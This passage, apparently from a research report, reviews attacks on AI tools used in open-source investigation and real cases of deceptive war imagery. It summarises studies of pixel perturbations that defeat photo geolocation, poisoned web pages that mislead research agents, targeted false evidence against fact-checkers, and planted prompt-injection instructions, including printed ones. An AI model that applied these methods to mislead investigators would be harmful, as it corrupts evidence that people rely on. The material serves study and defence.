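|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 → 54 km | 19% → 2% | 89% → 74% |
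| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 → 41 km | 19% → 2% | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 → 41 km | 17% → 4% | 87% → 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 26 km | 18% → 3% | 99% → 86% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 60 → 327 km | 7% → 0% | 76% → 51% |

Once the photos were altered, the models could hardly ever name the street, but most of them still usually named a place in the same region. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5 much, as its median error on altered photos was 49 km at the lowest reasoning setting and 41 km at the highest.

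Three evaluators rated the altered photos above 4.85 out of 5, both for looking natural and for resembling the originals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can damage small lettering. Some of its effect may therefore come from making signs harder to read rather than from the nudges towards a false location.

### Any wrong place or a chosen one

Someone who wants to pass off a street in one country as a street in another needs a targeted attack. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this on chatbots, because their method steers each photo towards a particular false location. They didn't count how often a model named that location, but readers can largely infer this from their figures.

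In one experiment, the researchers altered the Californian photos to steer the models towards the capitals of Australia, China and India in turn. The alterations made GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 less precise, but every location they gave was still within 750 km of the true one, so none was near a target capital.

This was a hard test for the attack, though, because the question asked for addresses with a state abbreviation and a ZIP code, which strongly implied that the photos were American. The Street View test had no such hint, and the models made more large errors. GPT-5 placed 19% of the altered scenes more than 2,500 km from the true location, compared with 3% of the originals. Wang and colleagues don't report where those guesses landed. To hide the country, they repainted houses, trees and plants, an approach close to the visible edits in GeoCloak.

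Liu and colleagues argue that targeted attacks are poorly suited to geolocation because they make a photo's features resemble those of another picture, and those features cover much more than location. M-Attack, the strongest rival they tested, led GPT-4o to describe things that weren't in the photo. This is also a problem for a deceiver, because an investigator who reads that a street scene contains a beach umbrella, for example, will know that something is wrong.

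Niccoli and colleagues have shown that pixel changes can make a locator place a photo in a chosen location when the attacker knows the locator. None of these experiments shows the same for a closed chatbot. The 60% success rate on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash suggests that larger changes might work, but that attack didn't target locations. For now, a false sign is a better-tested way to move a chatbot's guess towards a particular town, and it needs no mathematics.

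### Compression and purification

Social media platforms usually shrink and recompress photos, which changes pixel values, but in tests so far this kind of processing hasn't wiped out the perturbations. Liu and colleagues found that GeoShield still caused large errors after heavy JPEG compression or blurring. When Wang and colleagues shrank their photos to 1,080 pixels and compressed them, GPT-5's median error on the altered photos stayed at about 71 km, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 34 to 58 km.

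Compression also made the models worse on untouched photos, with GPT-5's median error rising from 5 to 24 km. Some of the apparent robustness therefore just reflects the loss of detail. Both teams simulated the processing rather than uploading photos to a real platform. Niccoli and colleagues left compression to future work, so nobody knows whether the RoadTrip Attack's much fainter changes would survive it. Visible edits are more certain to survive. After Shi and colleagues compressed their photos containing altered signs and flags, GPT-5-mini placed 10% within 25 km of the true location, compared with 9% before.

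An investigator could also try to remove the changes on purpose. DiffPure, a purification method, adds some noise to a picture and has a diffusion model rebuild it, in the hope that the perturbation disappears along with the noise. Wang and colleagues applied it to their own altered photos. The table shows the percentage of photos that each model placed within 25 km:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
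|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 50% |
| Original, purified | 30% | 47% |
| Altered | 20% | 27% |
| Altered, purified | 23% | 33% |

Purification recovered little accuracy at this distance. It helped more with large errors, reducing GPT-5's average error on the altered photos from 194 to 50 km. But GPT-5 lost almost half of its good answers on the original photos when they were purified, so an investigator who purified every photo as a precaution would lose a lot of accuracy on unaltered ones.

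These percentages are rough. Wang and colleagues describe this subset as 150 photos, but nearly all of their figures are multiples of 1/30, which suggests a much smaller sample.

### Several photos and several models

Investigators rarely depend on one picture or one model, so Wang and colleagues tested whether pooling would defeat their method. They first took sets of three photos from nearby places, asked a model to locate each one, and had GPT-5.4 combine the three written analyses. With original photos this worked very well, putting 78% of GPT-5's sets within 25 km. With altered photos the figure was 25%, hardly better than for single altered photos. Claude Opus 4.5 did somewhat better, at 44%, compared with 88% for the originals. (The paper gives 50 sets, but the percentages don't fit that number either.)

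Combining five models' answers about each photo placed 70% of the originals within 25 km of the correct location, but only 33% of the altered photos. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.4 often gave extra weight to a misleading detail because it appeared in several models' answers, which is another reason to distrust agreement between chatbots.

GeoVista, the open-source model that zooms in and searches the web, placed only 10% of the original photos and 7% of the altered ones within 25 km. That is too few to show whether these tools help.

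These tests don't match an investigator's usual situation very well. GPT-5.4 worked from written analyses instead of comparing the photos. More importantly, the experiment involved a single person's post in which every photo had been altered. An investigator looking into an explosion may also have a neighbour's video and an agency photo that the deceiver never touched. A model should locate those as well as usual, and the disagreement with the altered photos would be a useful warning, but this is an inference that the researchers didn't test. Shi and colleagues make the related point that altered photos of one place contradict each other if each points to a different false location.

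### What an investigator can still see

A person looking at a photo with altered pixels can still read the shop sign, count the floors of the building and compare the junction with a satellite image. If a chatbot names a town 50 km from the right one, the investigator will probably search it, find no match, and lose an afternoon. A false sign is more dangerous because it can mislead the person as well as the model. These are again inferences from how geolocation works, because none of these teams gave working investigators altered photos and a model's wrong answers and watched what they did.

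The risk is greater when nobody compares the photo with a map. An organisation that uses a model to sort thousands of pictures by region, and looks only at those the model places in one city, could miss an altered photo. An untargeted attack would be enough, because the attacker only needs the model to choose a wrong city.

Sometimes the changes are visible. Niccoli and colleagues write that GeoShield's noise is clearly visible, and volunteers in Xu and colleagues' comparison judged almost none of the pictures from a pixel attack to be natural. Wang and colleagues' changes are much harder to spot, but making them took about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, which would be slow for a long video.

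All of these attacks may also become less effective over time, because a photo stays online after the models improve. Shi and colleagues warn that changes computed to fool today's models may not fool the next ones. These geolocation experiments tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and older or weaker chatbots, but none of the newer Fable or Gemini 4 models. An investigator who suspects that a photo has been altered can try a newer model.

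Finding a perturbation wouldn't prove that someone meant to deceive an investigation, because whoever added it may only have wanted to keep their home address private.

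## Experiments with false sources and planted instructions

If an AI tool searches the web before it answers, someone can mislead it about a picture without altering the picture, by publishing a false page. In experiments, a single false page was often enough to change the tool's answer. Most of these experiments used general research questions or shopping advice, so they apply to geolocation only indirectly. Attacks on AI fact-checkers come closest to open-source investigation.

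### Getting into the search results

Suppose an investigator gives the clip of the burning apartment block to a research agent, a model that runs its own searches and writes up what it finds. The agent turns the clip into search terms and gets a list of titles and snippets. It opens some pages, takes notes, perhaps searches again, and writes a report with citations. Now suppose a deceiver has published a page that places the clip in the wrong city. The deception works only if the search engine returns that page, the agent accepts its claim, and the claim remains in the final report.

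Agents tend to retrieve the same few pages however the user words the question, which makes it easier for an attacker to plant text that they will read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. Pages that the public can add to, such as Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker can therefore add a comment to a popular thread instead of building a website and hoping that it ranks well.

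The researchers simulated such comments by altering search results before they reached the agent, so no false text went online. When agents received an altered snippet, they mentioned the planted name in 38% to 51% of their reports, although the added text could be as short as 13 words. When they read whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text made up at most 4%, they mentioned the name in 30% to 53% of their reports.

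Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Investigators could hardly exclude these pages anyway, because user posts are often their evidence.

### One false page among true ones

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether an agent that reads several pages notices when one of them contradicts the others. They generated 15,476 articles about fictional events, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model hardly searched any more than before, and its stated confidence stayed high. A small group of people who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

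*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a similar test on newer models. Each of its 100 questions had an answer that an agent could work out from several records, but that no single record stated. For example, to find the one supplier with both a valid safety certificate and a perfect delivery record in March, the agent had to combine certificate dates with shipping logs. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking article that named a different supplier. These are the percentages of correct answers:

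| Model | Records only | With one false article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Most of the new errors repeated the false article's answer exactly. GPT-5.4 found at least one relevant true record in every run, but with the false article present it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records at once, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the false article. So it could mostly resolve the conflict between the false article and the true records, but it often stopped searching before it had found enough evidence to do so.

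Geolocation probably has the same weakness, because the true evidence for a location is usually indirect, such as a church tower or the angle of a junction on a satellite image, while a false caption names the town outright.

Telling GPT-5.4 in general terms to verify what it retrieved raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Telling it to check summaries against the underlying records raised the score to 67, but the researchers wrote that instruction with this attack in mind. GPT-5.4 adopted the false claim on 54% of the questions it had previously answered correctly when the claim came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, and on 84% when it came from a trade publication.

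### Support that looks independent

A deceiver can also make a false claim look well supported. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, invented 154 brands and mixed 770 pages about them into 72,039 real web pages. In one version, the false pages simply praised the brands. In another, the same number of pages also offered ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback, all fabricated. The table shows how often four of the ten agents recommended an invented brand after seeing one, with and without a warning to be cautious:

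| Agent's model | Bare claim | With false support | Bare claim, warned | With false support, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 60.3% |

Without the warning, the agents rarely looked for independent evidence about a brand and found it in only about 2% of runs. The warning raised this to 17%, whether or not the pages contained false support. Even with this extra checking, warned agents recommended the invented brands more often when the pages contained false support (39% of the time) than when they didn't (29%).

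The contents of the false pages seem to matter more than their number. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source agents, each running on three models, on 100 research tasks, with and without planted documents that argued for a false conclusion. One planted document raised the share of reports reaching that conclusion from zero to 54.7%, and five raised it only to 58.3%. Documents written like academic papers misled the agents more often (61%) than those written like social media posts (37.5%).

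Zhu and colleagues also found that a document's rank in the search results changed adoption by less than two percentage points. Shah and Ozgur had suspected that models rely on the top result, but they tested only that position. If Zhu and colleagues' result holds generally, a deceiver's document needs to reach the first page of results but doesn't need to rank first.

Timing mattered far more. The agent adopted the false document's conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report, presumably because no later search could displace it.

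The researchers kept only documents that all five models identified as misleading when asked to check them. Three of those models also ran the agents that the documents later misled. A model that can debunk a page when asked about it may therefore fail to do so during a long task.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the agents, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of its reports. Asking the agent to verify evidence reduced that share to between 37% and 57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20% and 58%. The second agent searched the same poisoned collection, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

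### Attacks on AI fact-checkers

Automated fact-checkers have some protection against false sources because they split a claim into smaller questions and research each one. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a letter in which the actor Sean Connery supposedly refused to appear in an Apple commercial. A false page saying that friends had confirmed the letter might fool a system that searches only for the whole claim. A system that also searches for who first published the letter finds that it was a satirical website.

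He and colleagues designed an attack that gets around this. Their program guesses which smaller questions a fact-checker will ask and writes false evidence for each. It also uses the fact-checker's explanation of its original verdict to identify the points the verdict rests on, and concentrates the false evidence there.

They tested the attack on two systems, DEFAME and InFact, using claims that professional fact-checkers had already assessed and that each system had judged correctly. The systems searched a prepared collection of about 823 pieces of evidence per claim, to which the researchers added short false texts. The table shows how often the verdict flipped from true to false or the reverse:

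| False texts added | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 8 per claim) | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| 2% | 52.0% | 54.5% |
| 4% | 58.4% | 56.6% |
| 8% (about 66 per claim) | 63.6% | 59.9% |

At the 1% level, false texts made up 65% of the evidence that DEFAME's search step retrieved, because the attackers had written them to match its likely searches.

The published explanations helped most when the attackers could add only a few texts. When He and colleagues spread eight texts evenly over the questions instead of concentrating them, the attack's success rate on InFact fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Open-source investigators publish their reasoning so that others can check it, but this could also help attackers.

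He and colleagues also tried three defences at the 1% level. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered the attacks' success rates to 39.4% on both systems. Discarding evidence suspiciously similar to other evidence lowered them to about 26%. The third defence was to look for unnatural wording, but the false texts read much like the genuine ones. They call current defences ineffective, which seems too harsh on discarding similar evidence, since it prevented about two in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

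Both fact-checkers ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so current systems may be harder to deceive. The researchers also put the false texts directly into the collection, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them into a search engine's results.

### False sites in real chatbot answers

In March 2026, a television programme showed that fake web pages can influence what deployed chatbots recommend. According to Bi and colleagues, the programme invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed the product among their top recommendations.

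The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), an earlier report by the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than human readers. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming".

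Audits have produced conflicting results on how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. They repeated the falsehood in 33.55% of responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found much lower rates than NewsGuard did. In April 2025 its researchers collected 416 answers from four chatbots, using 13 prompts. They found that 5% of the answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

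The choice of questions explains part of the gap. The 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow prompts, 14 from prompts NewsGuard had used and 20 from prompts the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, topics with few reliable sources, so a search returns whatever exists. Ridl, a journal on Russian affairs, also argues that the two audits are compatible.

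*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, October 2025) reported on 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine. About 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. Leading questions again raised the share of answers citing Russian state-tied sources, from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view.

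ChatGPT also cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Such copies can make one source look like several. Lawfare describes how a story repeated on enough fringe sites appears better supported when chatbots summarise them.

For ordinary questions about the news, the Pravda network's influence looked small in 2025. But an investigator may ask about a video posted an hour ago from a village that no newspaper has covered. That is almost by definition a data void, and the deceiver may have published the first page that names a location. The audits tested written claims, so they don't measure how often this happens with footage.

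### Planted instructions

Prompt injection plants an instruction, such as to ignore other evidence, rather than a false fact. This can work because a model receives the user's question, the retrieved pages and any text in an image as one stream, and can't reliably identify which instructions to follow.

In He and colleagues' experiment, planted instructions were not very effective. At the 1% level, texts that ordered a particular verdict flipped 19.3% of DEFAME's verdicts and 16.1% of InFact's, barely more than texts that only asserted or denied the claim (17.8% and 14.6%). The researchers suggest that fact-checkers rarely retrieve such instructions, but they made up 43% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved, so it must have ignored many of them.

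In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) also found that false information was the greater danger. They tested 17 models on 300 cases, adding one unreliable website to real search results in each case. The cases covered five risks, including prompt injection and misinformation, and hard-to-verify misinformation misled the models most. GPT-4.1 mini did worst, producing the unsafe result in 90.5% of cases when it had to answer from a single search. Agents based on GPT-5 did much better. Reminding models that sources might be unreliable helped only a little.

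Instructions can be much more effective when a model sees them in a scene. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed printed instructions on everyday objects without knowing what the user would ask. Across ten vision-language models, the attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulated environments. They succeeded more than 80% of the time in trials with a camera on a ground vehicle, even when distance and lighting changed.

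Those models were navigating or answering questions about their surroundings, not locating photos. The closest geolocation result comes from GeoSTA, whose margin text included an instruction to trust the false location. An investigator would see an instruction printed on a poster in the photo, but might never open the web page where an agent had found one.

### What researchers have tested on OSINT tools

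The survey of 74 studies by Palmieri and colleagues, completed in July 2026, found very few measurements of how reliable AI tools for open-source investigation are. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination, a model's invention of false content, as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete OSINT system hallucinated. It found a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce and with nobody trying to deceive the system.

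The survey's finding that researchers had tested agentic systems only under benign conditions now needs some qualification. Wu and colleagues tested GeoVista, which searches the web, on edited photos. He and colleagues had attacked fact-checking agents in 2025, although the survey, which leans towards cybersecurity, may not count fact-checking as OSINT. Zhu and colleagues, Bi and colleagues and *DRNOISE* all tested research agents with deliberately false evidence, but none tested them on working out where or when a picture was taken.

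Such general results may not carry over well to realistic tasks. Palmieri and colleagues describe a multiple-choice cybersecurity test on which GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. But when other researchers gave models a realistic version of an analyst's work, no model produced acceptable reports on complex attackers.

In geolocation, the picture itself provides evidence that a false web page can't change. If the page names a town whose main street looks nothing like the one in the clip, an agent with access to maps could find the mismatch. No similar check was possible for the fitness tracker, because it never existed. An agent can safely reject a brand that no independent source mentions, but rejecting a picture for the same reason can be a mistake, as it was when GPT-5 dismissed a genuine photo from Gaza.

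## Cases in which deceptive footage reached investigators

Published accounts of real deceptions mostly describe fakes that fooled people rather than AI tools. Many of the fakes showed a real place, and some showed a real event, so they could pass checks that would have exposed an old clip with a new caption. When AI tools were used in the checking, the results were often inconclusive, and some people used them to discredit genuine photos.

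### The Evin Prison video

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. A six-second black-and-white clip that looked like security-camera footage showed the prison's gates blowing apart. Someone had probably made it with AI from an old photograph. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared the clip on X, and Sky News and the BBC used it almost immediately, according to *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025). The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD used it too.

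The clip of an explosion at Iran's Evin Prison, suspected of AI manipulation, could have passed several of the usual checks. Israel said it had fired on the prison, and Iran's judiciary confirmed the attack. The gates in the clip matched the prison's real gates, which anyone can look up on Google Street View. ABC News' *Video of explosion at Iran's Evin Prison suspected of AI manipulation* (2025) notes that the clip showed the strike in the correct location. ABC could also geolocate other videos of smoke around the prison, and a senior minister had vouched for the clip.

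Most of the evidence against the video was visible in the frame. The shrubs beside the gate were bare, although it was June. The straight lines of a door wobbled during the explosion, and the camera label was in English. CBS News reported that the sign above the door was wrong. GetReal, a company that detects deepfakes, found a photo from 2023 that matched the first frame. DW Fact Check, the verification team of another German broadcaster, compared the two and found the same missing tiles and bare shrubs. Alimardani and Gregory instead trace the source picture to a 2021 article. GetReal's co-founder Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley, concluded that someone had probably given the old photo to an image-to-video generator.

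AI tools contributed little to this conclusion. Farid told ABC that the clip's quality was too poor for GetReal's models to analyse. DW Fact Check points out that the low quality and the change to black and white also made reverse image search harder. Dating the clip by its vegetation, a routine check, would have worked better than either method. None of these accounts mentions a newsroom asking an AI model about the clip before using it.

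The New York Times, the BBC and ARD removed the video, and the Times added a note that the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated". By then the video had misled viewers about the strike by showing a precise hit on a gate. The real bombs killed prisoners, visiting relatives and nearby residents. Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80.

Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, an investigation by the research group Citizen Lab, linked the clip to a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to revolt. They think that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network. Their timeline of the day is unusually precise:

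| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17–12:18 | Israel bombs the prison, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 11:52 | An account in the network first mentions an explosion there |
| 12:05 | Another account in the network posts the fake clip |
| 12:06 | The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find appears on X |
| 12:09–12:33 | Other accounts in the network claim to have heard the explosions |
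| 12:36 | The network starts calling on people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

Fittarelli and colleagues argue that the operators must have known about the strike in advance. In support of this, the network posted a second, professionally edited video within an hour of the last bombs. The timing of the first clip is weaker evidence, because it appeared 48 minutes after the bombing began, and someone who had the old photo could have generated six seconds of video in that time. GetReal also traced the earliest copy it found to a Telegram channel, so the network may have spread a clip that somebody else made.

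For a newsroom, it matters more that the fake appeared before the genuine footage. Finding no older copy of a video is usually evidence that it is genuine, but a fake generated that morning wouldn't have an older copy either.

### The Borhan Street video

The video from Borhan Street in Tajrish passed stronger checks, and experts still disagree about it. The 12-second clip, apparently from a traffic camera, shows two explosions about a second apart on 15 June 2025. One hits a building, and the other throws cars and motorcycles into the air at a junction.

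BBC Persian (2025) compared the video with pictures taken just after the strike and during rebuilding a few days later, and confirmed it as authentic. Sinaiee (2025), in *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll*, reports that Factnameh also judged it genuine. Neither report names Borhan Street, but the place, the date and the explosions match, so this is very probably the video that WITNESS discusses. Farid, who had doubted the Evin clip, found no conclusive signs of fakery in this one, and neither did BBC Verify.

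The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensic experts that WITNESS set up to examine suspected fakes, doubted the footage because of blurring and oddly moving motorcycles. Some of its AI-based detection tools also found evidence of generative AI, which supported those doubts.

Those tools were analysing footage that someone had filmed off a screen. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) explains that each such copy removes metadata and obscures the traces that detectors look for. Many detectors are also built to analyse faces, which makes them ineffective on explosions. These problems could hide a real manipulation or cause a false alarm. Wojciak and anlen also describe a tool that flagged a video from a Georgian court case as AI because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle.

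Accounts also differ on when the video appeared. WITNESS gives the day of the strike, while Sinaiee gives 3 July and BBC Persian described the footage as newly released on 4 July. The later date is more likely, since both of the July reports were written that week and treat the video as new. If the video did appear then, an editor would have had 18 days to alter it, but investigators would also have had plenty of other pictures to compare it with.

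That comparison makes it very unlikely that someone fabricated the whole scene, but it doesn't rule out changes to a few motorcycles or pedestrians. BBC Persian mentions that a journalist later published a higher-quality version. A forensic test of that version, or of the camera's original file, would be more informative than another test of the screen recording. Until someone publishes such a test, it remains unclear whether smaller details were altered.

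People still assume that local detail makes a video more credible. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound*, from March 2026, notes that the sign at a clinic's entrance and other details matched the real compound, and that AI-generated videos typically lack such details unless the place is already well known. This rule is reasonable, and the Evin gate fits its exception for well-known places. But an image-to-video generator needs only one photo of a place, so the exception may cover far more than famous landmarks.

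### Altered satellite images

A false satellite image can mislead investigators either as the false claim itself or as the reference they use to check other footage.

An example of the first comes from March 2026, when the Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted two images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. DW traced them to a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, and matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture dated 10 February 2025. The "after" image was an AI-altered version of the same picture. Dawn reports that a row of cars stood in identical positions in both, which would be unlikely if the images had been taken more than a year apart, before and after an air strike. The post got more than 950,000 views, though no newsroom is named in these accounts as having accepted the image.

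Strick adds that separate satellite images showed real damage at the Bahrain base after an Iranian attack. An investigator who concluded from the fake that nobody had hit the base would also have been wrong.

The military site near St Petersburg that was hidden by copied trees on Yandex Maps is an example of the second kind. The Finnish broadcaster Yle reported it in August 2026. The repeated squares of forest were easy to notice, and Strick found the buildings on Google Earth and in the mapping company Esri's archive of satellite images. He had earlier found copied forest over a military area in Seoul on the Korean service Naver Maps. Google Earth blurs that area, but Esri's archive shows its roads and buildings. Hiding sites this way predates generative AI. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands and found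 trees, fields and invented roads where a weapons storage area should have been.

An investigator who checks a genuine video filmed inside such a site against the altered map won't find the buildings on the map and may reject the video. An AI model that used the same map could make the same mistake, so access to maps helps models only if the maps are accurate.

Strick recommends comparing images from several providers, but this became harder in 2026. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in April, Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. According to The Decoder, its competitor Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. Google briefly added an image generator to Google Earth that could produce fake satellite views, then withdrew it after criticism.

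### Fakes from photo agencies

In early March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 photos of Iran from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them. The photos came from the Iranian agency SalamPix. According to DW Fact Check's *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (2026), SalamPix supplied the French agency Abaca Press, which passed the pictures to other agencies, and these supplied newsrooms. RTL Nieuws in the Netherlands had published three of the fakes and Der Spiegel had published one. DW found that it, too, had used SalamPix images.

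Every newsroom in this chain had a reputable supplier. German law has an "agency privilege" that generally lets media outlets rely on material from established news agencies. DW receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day, so its staff can't examine each one.

A close look would have shown that the pictures were fake. One supposedly showed the aftermath of a missile strike in Tehran. The writing on a wall and a car was in no real language, the walls bulged, and a car and a bus matched no existing model. In another, a gunman wore two different shoes. DW Fact Check also found typical AI errors in a SalamPix picture of a protest in November 2022, which suggests that fakes may have gone unnoticed for years. The agencies blocked SalamPix or told clients to stop using its images, and DW published corrections. DW Fact Check attributes the discovery to journalists' suspicions and doesn't credit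 an AI tool.

### AI-enhanced photos

People also use AI to sharpen genuine photos, and the tools can add details the camera didn't record. In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Videos showed the agent in a mask, which X users asked Grok to remove. Grok filled in the covered part of the face with made-up features.

Posts with such images soon named the wrong man. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found that the name belonged to the owner of a gun shop in Missouri. According to Gizmodo, he told a local newspaper that messages had flooded his Facebook account. He didn't work for the immigration service, wasn't in Minnesota, and had hair 20 inches long. The publisher of Minneapolis's main newspaper, who has the same name, also had no connection to the shooting.

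The published reports don't explain how the name became attached to the face, so the AI images may have lent credibility to a rumour that started elsewhere. PolitiFact couldn't establish which accounts first shared the images. Farid warned in NPR (2026) that an enhanced face may look clear and still be useless for identifying anyone. Social media users made this mistake, but an investigator who sharpened a blurry face or number plate would run the same risk.

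Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and someone used AI to enhance a blurry frame from a genuine video of the shooting. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people saw a gun in the enhanced version. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* lists other false details in the image, including a boot turned into something like a jagged rock.

An AI-enhanced photo can also make a real event look fake. In March 2026, several media outlets published a sharp picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. In the picture, the pilot had four fingers on each hand. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026) reports that AFP's fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in it.

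The picture carried a mark that correctly showed Google's AI had processed it, but not how much the AI had changed it. A hurried checker could have relied on the mark alone and called the whole scene fake. AFP found a blurry version on Telegram that matched exactly, which its AI detection tools classified as real. A video showed the same scene, satellite images confirmed the location, and Kuwait had reportedly shot down three American jets by mistake that day.

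An altered picture of a fire near the airport in Erbil, Iraq, carried Google's mark and showed far larger flames and more smoke than the original. Both versions would have passed a geolocation check.

### Genuine photos dismissed as AI

An air strike hit Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March 2026, and the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photos, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, as evidence that the photos were very likely AI-generated. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026), anlen and Alimardani showed the heatmaps to two forensic experts. Neither thought they looked like real forensic output, and one believed AI had generated them.

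A second photographer had documented the same scene seconds later from another position. That record is much better evidence than a chatbot's verdict, but someone had to look for it. Kouchari posted his unedited and edited versions side by side, predicted that this wouldn't convince his accusers, and later deleted the post.

Kouchari's pictures had reached newspapers through a service connected to Abaca, apparently the same French agency that distributed the SalamPix fakes. An investigator could not have told his photos from the fakes by their supplier alone.

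A week later, an account that called itself a research institute used real forensic methods to challenge a New York Times photo of a crowd in Tehran. But it had run the tests on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, and screenshots add their own compression marks. The account's thread got more than 600,000 views.

Someone can also edit a genuine photo so that it looks fake. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes a picture of an injured man at Gaza's Al-Shifa hospital that someone had altered with AI to give him a third leg. The altered picture circulated in April 2024 as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The investigator Tal Hagin traced it to the original. A detection tool that correctly flagged the altered picture would have helped the deceiver unless the user also found the original.

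### The Al-Ahli hospital explosion

Visual investigators can reach conflicting conclusions without any fake footage or AI tools. After the explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital on 17 October 2023, bystanders' videos showed where it happened and what it did but, as Columbia Journalism Review notes, not who was responsible. Several newsrooms first cited Gaza's health ministry, which blamed an Israeli strike. Visual investigation teams then studied the footage and disagreed.

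The Associated Press amended its analysis when new videos came out but kept its overall assessment. CNN added an editor's note, and the New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage. Malachy Browne, who helps lead the Times's visual investigations team, called the episode "disappointing" for open-source journalism. He told Columbia Journalism Review that impressive graphics and open-source material are no substitute for getting the reporting right.

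So an error in 2026 isn't necessarily due to AI, and it would be useful to know whether investigators make more mistakes now than they did in 2023. A collection of cases can't show this because it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Newsrooms rarely announce the fakes they rejected, and nobody can count the ones they accepted unknowingly. Even the SalamPix affair doesn't provide a rate, because ANP removed about 1,000 photos after suspecting some of them, and the number of actual fakes could be much smaller.

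The known cases are also unrepresentative. Fact-checkers in several countries examined the Evin clip because a minister had posted it and large newsrooms had published it. They might never examine a fake of a road outside a small town.

### Attacks on investigators' AI tools

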